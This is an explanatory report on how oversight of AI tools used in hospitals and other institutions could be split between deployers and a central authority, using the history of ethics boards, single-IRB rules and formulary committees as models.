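# Splitting AI oversight between deploying institutions and a central authority

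## How ethics boards and formulary committees share work with a central authority

Hospitals, employers, banks and public agencies use many AI systems that other organisations built. For example, a hospital might buy software that reads patients' records and warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Someone has to check that the warnings are accurate enough to help and that the nurses can act on them. The hospital could do this itself, or a national regulator could do it once for every hospital. Most likely each will do some of the checking, and it is hard to decide who should do which parts.

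The developer, called the provider in the European Union's AI Act, is the organisation that builds an AI system or puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the hospital. Some laws now give deployers duties of their own. A central authority is a regulator or other national body whose decisions apply to all deployers. Local review is review by a committee of the institution where the work happens. Central review is a single review that counts for many institutions, whether a regulator or another designated body carries it out.

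Medicine has divided oversight between institutions and central authorities for about half a century, in two quite different systems. Ethics boards decide whether research on people may start, and formulary committees decide which approved drugs a hospital will stock. Both sit inside the institution and work under a national authority, and central bodies have taken over some of the work of each.

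### The ethics board

An ethics board is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US and a research ethics committee in many other countries. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, begins its legal history in 1932, when the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute set out to record the natural course of syphilis in a study of hundreds of African American men, some with the disease and some without. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the men with syphilis were not offered it until an Associated Press article exposed their mistreatment in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required any organisation applying for federal health money for research on people to set up a board to review that research.

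The Act also created a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the principles for such work. In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other agencies adopted a shared set of regulations based on these principles, the Common Rule, for research that they conduct or support. Nineteen departments and agencies besides HHS now follow it in its original or revised form. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, has similar rules for trials of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them. Research outside both sets of rules, such as a privately funded study of a new surgical technique, does not need a board's review under federal law.

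An ethics board has at least five members of varied backgrounds. Under the Common Rule text in FindLaw's *IRB membership*, at least one member must have no tie to the institution, personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but otherwise takes no part. The board may invite outside specialists when it lacks the knowledge to judge a study, but they cannot vote. FDA's regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, require a majority of members to be present at a full meeting, including at least one whose main concerns lie outside science. A study passes if most of those present approve it.

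The researcher sends the board the study's written plan, called a protocol, and the consent documents for participants. Members check whether the plan keeps risks as low as possible, whether the researcher will select participants fairly, whether people will learn enough to decide freely about joining, and whether their data will stay confidential. The board may then approve the study, require changes as a condition of approval, or refuse. The institution's leaders may stop a study the board has approved, but they may not allow one it has refused.

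Ethics boards review riskier studies more closely. Anonymous surveys can be exempt. One experienced member can approve certain studies of minimal risk, where the likely harm is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. The full board reviews riskier studies, then reviews them again at least once a year while they run.

Two federal offices, both within HHS, oversee the boards. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) enforces the Common Rule for research that HHS supports, and FDA enforces its own rules. In April 2021, GAO counted 2,303 US boards, at 1,780 organisations, that had reviewed at least one federally covered study in the year before they registered. Another 1,130 had registered without reviewing any. The two offices write the rules, publish guidance and inspect some of the boards, but they do not repeat the boards' ethical judgement on each study. OHRP also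 warns on its website that registration does not mean it has evaluated a board's competence.

For a new drug, FDA also decides whether a trial can start. The trial's sponsor (the company or agency that initiates it) must apply to FDA before testing the drug in people. The application takes effect after 30 days unless FDA puts the trial on hold, according to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026). An ethics board must approve the trial too, and neither body can overrule the other's refusal.

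### From many boards to one

This arrangement suited a study at one hospital, but a trial at forty hospitals could mean forty reviews of the same protocol, each with its own forms, timetable and requests for changes. Since 1981, FDA regulations had allowed institutions in a joint study to accept another qualified board's review, but nothing required them to. Between 2006 and 2020, federal agencies moved from encouraging single review to requiring it.

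In March 2006, FDA's non-binding guidance *Using a Centralized IRB Review Process in Multicenter Clinical Trials* recommended one central board for a multi-site trial. FDA argued that the system of ethics boards had developed when most trials ran at one site or a few, and that complete reviews at every centre now caused delay and expense without adding meaningful protection. The National Cancer Institute already had a specialist board that reviewed its late-stage trials in adults, and each hospital's own board could accept that review or do a complete one itself.

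Hospitals hesitated to rely on outside boards because they feared having to answer for those boards' mistakes. OHRP tried to remove that fear. In 2009 it asked for public comment on holding boards directly accountable, and in 2010 it told Carolinas Medical Center that an outside board, not the institution relying on it, would be liable for the board's breaches of the Common Rule.

In June 2016, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder, issued a policy requiring all US sites running the same protocol with NIH funding to use one ethics board (NIH, 2016). The plan for doing so became a condition of the award. Many universities had asked for incentives instead of a mandate. NIH kept the broad scope but delayed the start from May 2017 to 25 January 2018.

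The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, removed the requirement that boards overseeing device trials be local. A month later, HHS and the other agencies published a revised Common Rule. Since 20 January 2020, its section on joint studies has required US institutions to "rely upon approval by a single IRB" for the part of the research conducted in the United States.

FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) describes two exceptions to single review. One applies when a law, including the law of a Native American tribe, requires more than one review. The other applies when the federal agency supporting or conducting the study decides, and records, that single review is not appropriate. A hospital may still run its own review for its own purposes, but that review has no status under the Common Rule. FDA also proposed in this document to extend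 single review to the trials it regulates, which Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) still listed as a potential rulemaking.

A single IRB is one IRB whose decision binds all US sites of a multi-site study. The lead institution proposes a board and the funding agency accepts it, or the agency names one. The board is usually not a government body. It may be a university's board or an independent IRB, which has no tie to an institution that conducts or sponsors research and is often a company that the study's sponsor pays. Central review of research ethics in the US has mostly meant that one ordinary IRB decides for all sites, while OHRP and FDA keep the roles they had before.

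### What the hospital keeps

A reliance agreement makes this possible. It is a contract in which an institution accepts another body's review and the two divide the remaining duties. In a trial under the NIH policy, the single IRB carries out the initial and continuing reviews. Each hospital still obtains consent from its own patients, makes sure that its staff follow the approved protocol, and reports progress and unexpected problems to the board. A hospital may conduct a duplicate ethical review, but it can't use NIH money to pay for it. The two sides also decide who handles checks that are not strictly part of ethical review, such as those on radiation safety, the pharmacy and researchers' financial interests.

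The hospital also has to supply the local context, meaning facts about its people, staff, law and practice that could change the right decision there. For example, states differ on the age at which a patient can consent alone. A hospital may lack the services to treat a complication that the trial could cause, or may already be running three studies that recruit from the same small group of patients. FDA suggested that people who know the site could send these facts to the distant board in writing, or that members of the hospital's own board could join the distant board's discussions. It also suggested that the hospital's board could keep a limited review of the points that matter locally, such as the wording of the consent form.

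The FDA also expected written procedures, including one for how the hospital's board determines that the central board is qualified. Under the Common Rule text in eCFR's *Cooperative Research*, each institution remains responsible for safeguarding the rights and welfare of the people in the study, even when it relies on a central board.

### One drug through a formulary committee

For drugs in ordinary use, a hospital's formulary committee, usually called the pharmacy and therapeutics committee, decides which approved drugs the hospital stocks and on what conditions. Most of its members are pharmacists and doctors from several departments, often joined by nurses and a manager. American hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must have a formulary system that their medical staff establish. The hospital largely decides how the committee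 works.

Suppose FDA approves a new intravenous antibiotic for serious urinary infections. The manufacturer had to show in controlled trials that the drug works for the use on its label, and FDA has judged that the benefits outweigh the risks. Doctors across the country may now prescribe it, but no hospital has to buy it. FDA has not ruled on whether it is better than the antibiotics hospitals already stock, because a new drug does not have to be better than existing ones to be approved.

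The hospital's part starts when a clinician, in this case perhaps an infectious disease specialist, asks the committee to add the drug. The request typically covers which patients would receive it, roughly how many there would be each year, and what the current drugs fail to do for them. Many committees also ask whether the applicant has taken money from the manufacturer.

A pharmacist then writes a review, often called a monograph, from the published trials and the FDA's own documents. It covers how the drug works, what the trials measured, the side effects, the interactions with other medicines, and the dose for patients with weak kidneys. It also compares the drug with those the hospital already stocks and estimates the cost. A good review identifies mistakes that this particular hospital could make with the drug, such as confusing its vial with a similar one on the same shelf. It ends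 with a recommendation.

The committee discusses the review and votes to add the drug, decline it or put off the decision. Much of its influence lies in the conditions it attaches. It might allow the antibiotic only when a laboratory test shows resistance to older drugs and a specialist agrees. Pharmacists apply those conditions when an order arrives. A doctor who needs an unlisted drug for one patient can usually ask for an exception, so the committee's refusal is less final than an IRB's.

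Some months later, the pharmacy may check the records of patients who received the antibiotic to see whether doctors followed the conditions and how the patients fared. The committee also periodically reviews whole classes of similar drugs and drops those it no longer needs. A safety warning, a shortage or a cheap generic can prompt an earlier review of a drug. Hospital staff can report suspected side effects to the FDA, which can change the label or withdraw approval nationwide.

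### Two different kinds of decision

An IRB reviews a proposal to study an unproven treatment that may never have been given to a person, so it has to reason from the plan, laboratory and animal work, and experience with similar treatments. This is tolerable because the study is monitored and involves a limited number of people who know they are in an experiment and have agreed to it. A formulary committee has far more evidence because it reviews a drug after the central authority has examined it. It asks comparative and practical questions, such as whether the drug is worth having at that hospital and who should control it. The patients it decides for have not joined an experiment and reasonably assume that the hospital's medicines work.

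If a regulator has already examined the sepsis software, the hospital is in roughly the same position as a formulary committee. The product has passed a general test, and the hospital decides whether and how to use it. If no regulator has examined it, the hospital has evidence as thin as an IRB's, much of it from the developer. Yet the tool goes into routine care, as a formulary committee's drugs do, without a protocol, a consent form or an end date. Neither IRBs nor formulary committees were designed to approve products for routine care on such thin evidence.

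### Consistency, expertise and capture

Whoever divides the work needs some way to tell good review from bad, and three tests apply to any reviewer, local or central.

Review is consistent when committees that receive the same case under the same rules reach the same decision. Decisions may rightly differ because of local context, as when a hospital without intensive care refuses a trial that its larger neighbour accepts. But if two hospitals with the same patients, staff and law reach different decisions on the same protocol, the outcome depends on which committee happened to review it. A single IRB is always consistent in this sense because only one board decides, but that also means its mistakes reach every site, so consistency is worth having only if the shared decision is sound.

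Besides qualifications, reviewers need knowledge of the subject, time to apply it, and access to the facts the decision depends on. A formulary committee gets much of this from a pharmacist who does the reading before the vote, while an IRB can consult outside experts. With AI, these facts are split between the developer, which knows how it built and tested the system, and the hospital, which knows how many alerts a night nurse can answer.

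Capture occurs when a reviewer's decisions come to favor those who gain from approval, and it can happen without bribery. A university earns grant money from studies that its own board approves. An independent IRB depends on fees, and a doctor on a formulary committee may give paid lectures for the manufacturer. Central bodies are exposed too, since FDA gets part of its budget from fees that drug companies pay. The Common Rule bars IRB members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflict of interest. This stops researchers from voting on their own studies but does much less about colleagues whose employer also benefits.

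Institutional bias does not always amount to capture. Researchers who commented on the NIH policy complained that boards changed consent forms to manage their institutions' legal liability. Such changes put the institution ahead of the participants, but they do not make approval more likely.

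## Three views on who should review AI

The debate over who should review AI closely resembles the decades-old debate over who should review medical research. Some people want each institution to decide, because its own patients bear the risk. Others want a single review that applies everywhere. A third group wants a central body to judge whatever is the same at every site and each site to judge the rest. Most of the AI examples come from medicine.

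### The deploying institution should review

HHS received more than 300 comments on its 2015 proposal to require a single IRB, and more opposed it than supported it. *Requiring a Single IRB for Cooperative Research in the Revised Common Rule* (Dove, 2019) cites an analysis by Holly Taylor and colleagues of the comments on this proposal and a 2011 forerunner, which found that 60% of respondents opposed the mandate. The opponents included IRB members, administrators and institutions' lawyers, whose own work was at stake, so the count is weak evidence about who was right.

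George Annas, a professor of health law at Boston University, argued that compulsory central review would defeat the purpose of IRBs, "the responsibility to protect the local community and its members". He made this objection in a December 2015 letter to Jerry Menikoff, then the director of OHRP, which Klitzman, Pivovarova and colleagues (2019) quote in *Local Knowledge and Single IRBs for Multisite Studies*. Annas thought that no federal agency, least of all one whose job is to protect research subjects, should make a hospital give up that responsibility as a condition of joining a trial.

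The hospital asked these patients to join the trial and will probably treat them if it harms them, so this argument does not depend on the local board having better judgment than the central one. Relias Media's *IRBs, others comment on possible change to centralized IRB reviews* quotes a commenter, Glacken, who worried that an institution outside the review would still be responsible for its researcher's conduct but might not hear when something went wrong.

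Local boards can also know more about the subject. An official at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia told HHS that sponsors had proposed central boards with "little or no discernible experience with pediatric research". Central review can also shift inconsistency rather than remove it, as Hurley pointed out in *Unpacking the NPRM*, on the blog of PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics. A researcher with three joint studies under three outside boards may have to follow three sets of rules on payments, the age at which children must give their own agreement, and when a participant has to leave the study.

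Annas, the best-known defender of local boards, also wanted a strong central agency. In *Research Censorship on Campus*, a book review published nine days before the letter, he agreed with critics that many IRBs had become compliance offices, and he blamed university managers. He wanted the public to hold most of the seats on each board and to be able to attend its meetings. He also wanted OHRP to become an independent agency and act as a "national IRB", which would take over from local boards the review of extreme and unusual procedures, including emergency research and risky research on children or mentally ill people. It would also hear appeals from local boards and publish its reasons to build up a body of precedent.

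The case for formulary committees is a more practical version of the local argument. Antibiotic resistance varies from town to town, and hospitals differ in their specialists, their laboratories and the mistakes their pharmacies tend to make. A national list can't account for all of these differences.

The case for local review of AI rests on a technical argument that the case for local ethics review lacks. Researchers usually build a clinical prediction model on one set of patients and then test it on data from one or a few other hospitals, a step called external validation. If the model passes, people tend to treat it as safe and reliable anywhere. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) call this a fallacy. Researchers often choose the outside data because it is available, and a good score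 at two hospitals may not carry over to a third with different patients, staff and records.

The problem is worst for models that draw on how a hospital operates as well as on the patient's body. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. They write that if it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to question how, given how much the patients, care and record-keeping differ. Staff also respond differently to the same output, so a hospital can learn whether a tool is useful only by watching its own staff use it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. They expect performance to vary because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time.

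Youssef and colleagues want every hospital to validate a model locally before using it, and repeatedly afterward. The hospital first runs the model on its own past records. Then it runs the model in silent mode, where the model makes predictions about current patients but doesn't display them, and staff later compare the predictions with what happened. The developer or hospital uses the results to adjust the model before it goes live. The hospital keeps checking after that because a new patient population or a change in treatment can make a model that used to work unreliable.

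This two-page argument does not compare hospitals that validate with hospitals that don't. Even so, *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, reports growing calls for testing at each site before and after deployment. *From bedside to bench* agrees that no tool is ever fully validated, but still treats external validation as essential for any tool that will be used beyond the place where it was developed.

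Local review is the right choice if sites differ so much that a general test predicts little about any one of them, and if the sites can run good tests of their own. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a small hospital sees 50 cases of sepsis during the silent period and the software catches 30 of them. The hospital's best estimate is that the tool catches 60% of cases, but with so few patients the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Even small amounts of local data may help to adapt a model, as Youssef and colleagues say, but a sample too small to measure the tool's accuracy is also too small to confirm that the adapted version is better. Hospitals also don't benefit from their neighbours' findings unless somebody collects and shares the results.

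### One central review should bind every site

Menikoff had already argued in *The Paradoxical Problem with Multiple-IRB Review* (2010), a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, that extra reviewers can leave participants less safe. He wrote in its opening that separate reviews at every site bring few benefits and "may actually reduce the likelihood" that studies meet ethical standards. Check reproduces this opening in *Literature Review*, a set of slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute.

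His reason was that having many reviewers dilutes responsibility. When forty boards read the same protocol, each can assume that the others will catch what it misses. Getz (2011), in *Frustration with IRB Bureaucracy & Despotism*, relays the further argument that a board that finds a serious problem has little power to change a protocol it shares with dozens of other sites. Usually the board leaves the study or the sponsor drops the board, and the protocol stays the same.

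This argument depends on a board that notices a flaw being able to protect other sites as well as its own. Suppose a protocol has a serious flaw, and each of forty local boards has an independent 10% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 98.5%. But if a board that notices can only withdraw its own site, then on average four of the forty sites avoid the flaw. A single IRB with the same 10% chance would protect all forty sites one time in ten and none otherwise, which also averages four.

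So central review protects more people only if the central board is better at finding flaws than a typical local one. Menikoff's point about responsibility is a reason to expect this, since a board that knows it is the only reviewer may read more carefully. The arithmetic also shows, though neither side emphasised it, that forty boards would do far better than one if a single board's objection could change the protocol for everybody. The 98.5% figure is too high for real boards, because they read the same papers from the same sponsor and would tend to miss the same things, but forty boards would probably still have an advantage.

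HHS took up Menikoff's argument in 2011. It set out the single IRB idea in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early request for comments on a possible rule, and summarised it in a table, *Regulatory Changes in ANPRM*. HHS saw very little evidence that multiple reviews protected participants better, and thought they "might actually contribute to weakened protections" by spreading responsibility.

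Menikoff has since left, as OHRP reported in *Announcing the retirement of Dr. Jerry Menikoff* (2023), but HHS still holds his view and now states it more firmly. In its 2026 plan to speed up clinical trials, HHS complained about trials without federal funding in which "dozens of sites separately evaluate an identical document". It said the burden grows "without any corresponding benefit to research participants", but cited no study for that claim.

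One of the studies in Check's review does support it. Ravina and colleagues (2010) followed a Parkinson's disease trial at 42 sites, 37 of which used their own boards. On average each site made 5.2 changes to the consent form, and about three-quarters of the changes inserted the institution's standard wording. The forms became longer and harder to read, and the reviews cost $107,544 in fees and labour. No board made a substantive change to the protocol, as Menikoff would have predicted, although the boards would also have had no reason to change a protocol with nothing wrong in it.

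Supporters of central review add that local boards are overloaded and too close to the researchers. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) quotes the HHS Inspector General's finding that boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". Edgar and Rothman (1995), in *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond*, asked whether the leaders of an institution that depends on "the funds and fame brought in by clinical research" should appoint its reviewers. More recently, IFP, a think tank, described IRB processes that delayed important research by more than a year, and in one case by two and a half years. It blamed bureaucratic inertia, not ethical doubts.

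Part of the case for central review of drugs is uncontroversial, since hardly anyone thinks each hospital should repeat the FDA's assessment of a new medicine. The US Department of Veterans Affairs went further in 1997 and set up a national formulary for its own hospitals so that veterans would have access to the same medicines wherever they were treated. A single large buyer can also bargain for lower prices.

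The closest counterpart for AI is a proposal for shared testing laboratories. Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024), in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, observed that the US had no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively and keep assessing its effects in use. Their article called for a public-private network of assurance laboratories that would test models by agreed methods and publish reports on how they perform over time and at different sites. Agreed methods would be useful in themselves. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your Algorithm Ready for Prime Time* (2024) counted more than 200 suggestions for how to report an algorithm's performance. (Mayo Clinic Platform has a stake in the idea, since its president, John Halamka, co-wrote the proposal.)

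These laboratories would be a much weaker form of central review than a single IRB, because a hospital could read a laboratory's report and still decide for itself. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance*, Shah and colleagues also listed alternatives, including local, commercial and government-run laboratories, and suggested starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches.

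The plan has also had a modest start in practice. The Coalition for Health AI, the non-profit behind it, took 16 months to certify its first provider, which combines software from BeeKeeperAI with data from medical schools in New York and Atlanta. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, the provider will test how a model performs on nationally representative data but cannot validate it locally for health systems.

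Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies AI in medicine, urged FDA itself in written testimony to Congress in December 2025 to refocus evaluation on how well a tool predicts in representative data that was not used to train it (Obermeyer, 2025). He thinks this would let FDA streamline its processes, which would help small companies enter the market.

Supporters of a single federal rule for AI make a similar complaint about duplication. In his executive order of December 2025, President Trump objected that fifty different state regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. But the order targeted state laws, and a federal rule that replaced all of them could still leave every hospital to test its own software.

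Central review is the better choice if the thing under review is the same everywhere. A trial protocol is nearly the same at every site, but AI software may not be. Youssef and colleagues recall that after researchers criticised the local performance of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool from a large supplier of patient-record software, the company announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients. A laboratory that tests the general version of such a model is testing software that no hospital uses.

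The central body also has to be good. Dove, who supports the single IRB rule, concluded from research on ethics committees in the UK that consistency depends on committed national leadership and on support from the people who work in the system. He doubted that the US firmly had either.

### Divide the work by question

In the same 2011 Federal Register notice, HHS described a way to divide the work. It thought that judging a study's social value, scientific validity, risks, benefits and consent process did not generally require "the unique perspective of a local IRB". Judging whether a site or its researcher was suitable did require local facts, but institutions could supply those without a full ethical review. Where local views might matter more, such as when researchers recruit from certain vulnerable groups, HHS suggested that a local board could review that point alone, as FDA had suggested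 in 2006. It left foreign sites out of the proposal because an American board might not understand conditions abroad.

When oversight is fully divided, the site makes a decision that the central body cannot overrule. A site that only sends facts to a central board has less power. The current US system falls between the two, because the single IRB decides on the ethics but a hospital may still refuse to take part.

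Some questions are partly central and partly local. HHS put risks and consent on the central list, but one IRB chair told Klitzman and colleagues about a study that would pay each participant $100. That is not much money in the San Francisco Bay Area, but at a site in Mississippi it might be enough to pressure poor people into joining. A board that looked only at the protocol would miss this difference.

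The forms used to send local facts to the central reviewer can also be very short. SMART IRB, a national platform for single review, suggested one with only three questions, about state law, community or cultural differences, and whether adulthood begins at 18. Klitzman and colleagues would add questions about language, distance from the clinic, the cost of living, the researcher's record and workload, and the hospital's pharmacy.

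Oversight is easier to split for drugs than for AI because the FDA and the formulary committee decide different questions, and the boundary between their roles is clear.

W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, proposed a related division for AI in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* (2022). He worried that an AI tool built in a rich teaching hospital may behave differently in a poor clinic, where it could do the most good. Much medical AI will never go through central review as drugs do, and Price thought that even a thorough central review would struggle to guarantee quality across such varied settings. He therefore wanted tools evaluated where people use them, with government helping those places build the capacity to do it. The centre mainly equips the sites in Price's version, whereas in HHS's version it makes most of the judgements for them.

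Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte had proposed something close to a formulary committee for algorithms in *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* (2020). The name recalls antibiotic stewardship, in which hospital programmes oversee how doctors use antibiotics. A designated person or group would keep an inventory of the algorithms in use at a health system and check that they were safe, effective and fair. A true formulary committee would also decide which tools to admit, and could set conditions, such as use on one ward only, with a review after six months. Obermeyer's later advice to FDA is compatible with this, since a hospital committee could start from the regulator's test.

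A central authority should clearly review some defects. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes a widely used set of chest images in which 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube. A model trained on those images may learn to spot the tube, and then raise a false alarm over a patient who has a different tube for another reason. One careful examiner could find this fault for every buyer. Each institution should just as clearly judge for itself whether its nurses have time to answer a tool's alerts.

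Oversight can also be divided according to how widely an institution plans to use a model. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, which covers tools that predict lung problems around surgery, proposes matching the tests to the scope of use and the harm a wrong prediction could cause. A hospital that wants a model only for itself would test it on its own past and recent patients, then in silent mode. Testing across institutions becomes important when the model will be used elsewhere.

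This approach can work only if people can sort the questions fairly cleanly and someone is responsible for each one. Otherwise Menikoff's problem returns in another form, with the hospital assuming that the regulator checked the model's accuracy and the regulator assuming that the hospital will. Klitzman and colleagues found such grey areas even in research ethics, where reliance agreements exist to settle them. Hurley had warned in 2015 that moving decisions to outside boards would dilute the institution's own sense of responsibility.

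### Where the three views part

Few of these writers belong wholly to one camp. Shah and Michael Pencina co-wrote both the argument for local validation and the proposal for national laboratories, published about two months apart. The two proposals are compatible if the laboratory assesses whether a model is worth trying and the hospital then tests whether it works there. Price and Shah have since written together on national priorities for AI in health care, with Matheny, Goldsack and colleagues (2025). Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts that could be checked.

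Supporters of central review regard disagreement between committees mostly as error. Getz describes a general leaflet about clinical trials that a dozen IRBs reviewed. All of them asked for revisions, and one rejected it because it thought the word "hope" was coercive. Getz's own organisation wrote the leaflet, so he is hardly neutral, but it is hard to see what about that board's community would justify the rejection. Defenders of local review need to show that local context explains most such differences.

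They also disagree about how much local knowledge matters. Klitzman and colleagues interviewed 103 people at 20 IRBs that act as single IRBs, and many thought that people overstate the importance of local context. One chair said that "everybody has the same Starbucks". Others gave examples of things that a distant board would miss, such as a researcher with a reputation at the hospital for cutting corners. The sample leans towards the central side, because the researchers did not interview staff who worked only on local boards, and the four largest independent IRBs did not take part. For AI, a more direct test is to run the same tool at many hospitals and see how much its accuracy varies.

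A small hospital may have no one who can test a model, but a central authority can also lose its staff. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that in spring 2025 the Trump administration cut the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) to about 10 people, compared with about 40 at full staffing, and disbanded the committee that advised the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on protecting research subjects. Supporters of central review can't assume that the regulator will be well staffed.

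Each side suspects the other's reviewers of capture. Edgar and Rothman worried about institutions that depend on research income. Hurley worried that whoever picks the single IRB might choose one that gives easy approvals. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (2026) warns that private equity investment in commercial IRBs can create conflicts of interest that affect their reviews. There is a similar dispute over industry's influence on assurance laboratories. The important comparison is between the pressures on a local committee and those on whoever would replace it.

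The evidence is thinnest on whether centralising works. Check found 35 relevant articles, of which 22 were commentary, and the literature dealt more with efficiency than with the quality of review. In 2019, Klitzman and colleagues still knew of no published research that directly examined quality. When the FDA proposed its own single IRB rule, the AAMC, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals, replied that the data did not definitively show that single review is always more efficient and at least as protective. A fair test for AI would have some hospitals rely on a central report and others validate the same tools themselves, then compare how often each group adopted a tool that failed its patients.

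## Whether local committees agree on the same case

Researchers can use multi-site trials to check whether local context explains why committees disagree, because they send one protocol to every participating hospital's ethics board and can compare the replies. American researchers had many such sets of replies before single review became compulsory. The Department of Veterans Affairs has a national formulary, but it left ethics review to each hospital for years. Vick, Finan and colleagues needed separate approvals to study hernia patients at those hospitals, as they report in *Variation in Institutional Review processes for a multisite observational study*.

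### One protocol, many boards

*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman et al., 2001) collected the decisions of 16 IRBs on one trial. The trial compared two ways of ventilating patients with acute lung injury, one of which pushed less air into the lungs with each breath. Patients this ill often cannot consent for themselves, so the rules for consent by relatives matter. Five IRBs allowed consent by telephone and one waived consent altogether. Three allowed prisoners to enrol.

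Local context might explain some of this, for instance if one hospital treats prisoners and another has patients whose families live far away. But it doesn't explain the problems with the consent forms well, because federal regulations required the same basic elements at every hospital. Only three of the 16 approved forms contained them all. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. The forms also ranged from about an eighth-grade reading level to university level.

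Stair and colleagues (2001) compared how institutional review boards (IRBs) at 44 American centres responded to the same asthma trial. Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, report that 91% of those IRBs asked for changes to the consent form and 43% to the protocol. Protocol changes are more awkward because a trial needs the same design everywhere.

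Kästner and colleagues also sent two protocols of their own to boards in Germany and Austria. One study screened children for Fabry disease, an inherited disorder, and the other tested a device for removing clots from stroke patients. None of the 34 boards that reached a decision objected. Boards asked for 65 changes to the consent documents, of which 23 concerned readability and grammar and only two concerned the risks of the procedure. The boards were not judging independently, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of consistency. The board at the coordinating hospital had already approved each study after asking for 19 changes in one and 15 in the other, and two boards in each study simply accepted that approval.

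Boards also disagree about how much review a study needs, though which hospital runs it seldom affects whether it carries more risk than daily life. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* (Thompson, Kass and colleagues, 2012) describes a safety study in which researchers watched heart operations at five hospitals and interviewed staff about hazards. One hospital's full committee reviewed the study and required verbal consent from patients and operating-room staff, while another's IRB ruled it exempt, so consent was not required. In a genetic study of cystic fibrosis that Kästner and colleagues summarise, 24 of 31 IRBs held a full review, while seven judged the risk minimal and used a quicker procedure. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports on one protocol at 68 hospitals, where most IRBs used the quicker procedure, some declared the study exempt and 17%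 took it to the full board.

These choices can also affect which hospitals take part in research. The PARITY study approached hospitals in lower- and middle-income countries, and *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports whether their ethics boards required patient consent. Of 60 boards, 44 waived it. Among hospitals that joined the study, 82% of boards waived consent, compared with 47% among those that did not join. National laws differ, so not all of this variation is disagreement about ethics, but the study may have overrepresented hospitals with more permissive boards.

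Central boards can require more rounds of review than local ones. When 66 European boards considered an observational study of brain injury, 73% of the centres that applied to a central board needed extra rounds, compared with 20% of those that applied to a local one, according to *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*. The central boards may have been more careful or merely more demanding, and the number of rounds doesn't show which.

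Helfand and colleagues (2009), in *Variation in institutional review board responses to a standard protocol*, compared how six hospitals' IRBs responded to a trial of treatments for enlarged prostates. The boards differed significantly in the number and type of changes they wanted. Helfand and colleagues then sent the approved protocols to an IRB at another participating hospital. The responses in this second review were also inconsistent, although all the protocols eventually passed. The paper concluded that surgical trials may need a central board. The second review gives some reason to doubt this, since a central board would have its own preferences too.

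Local committees do sometimes agree on the same case. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a study at 14 hospitals in which nurses anonymously recorded problems in their daily work. A coordinating centre gave each hospital a completed application and consent form that the centre's own IRB had already approved. All 14 hospitals got approval without any revision to the protocol or consent form, and 12 of them used the quicker procedure. The study was easy to approve and the paperwork was good, so this doesn't show that boards would agree on a hard case. It does suggest that some disagreement comes from researchers at different sites filling in the forms differently.

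### Identical papers in England

The American comparisons mix differences between boards with differences between hospitals. English exercises come closer to separating the two. The Health Research Authority coordinates 67 research ethics committees in England, and a few times a year it sends about twenty of them a real application that has already been decided. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyses the minutes from two of these exercises. The committees reviewed the same documents under the same law and national procedures, so local facts can explain little of the difference between them.

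The first application proposed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine of the 15 committees gave a provisional opinion, which asks the researchers for changes or more information, and six gave an unfavourable one. The minutes did not make clear why some committees rejected the study when others with similar concerns did not. The committees raised 130 different themes, only eight of which were raised by more than half of the committees. The second application would have tested boxes that let a baby sleep more safely in its parents' bed. Fifteen committees gave provisional opinions and five gave unfavourable ones. Some thought including vulnerable young mothers was a problem, and others thought the research needed them.

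Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee by the share of its themes that more than half of the committees also raised. The average was 0.23 for the herbal trial and 0.35 for the sleep boxes, so most of the themes a typical committee raised were not common to a majority of committees. The scores depend on the quality of the minutes. The committees also knew they were taking part in an exercise and could not question the researchers.

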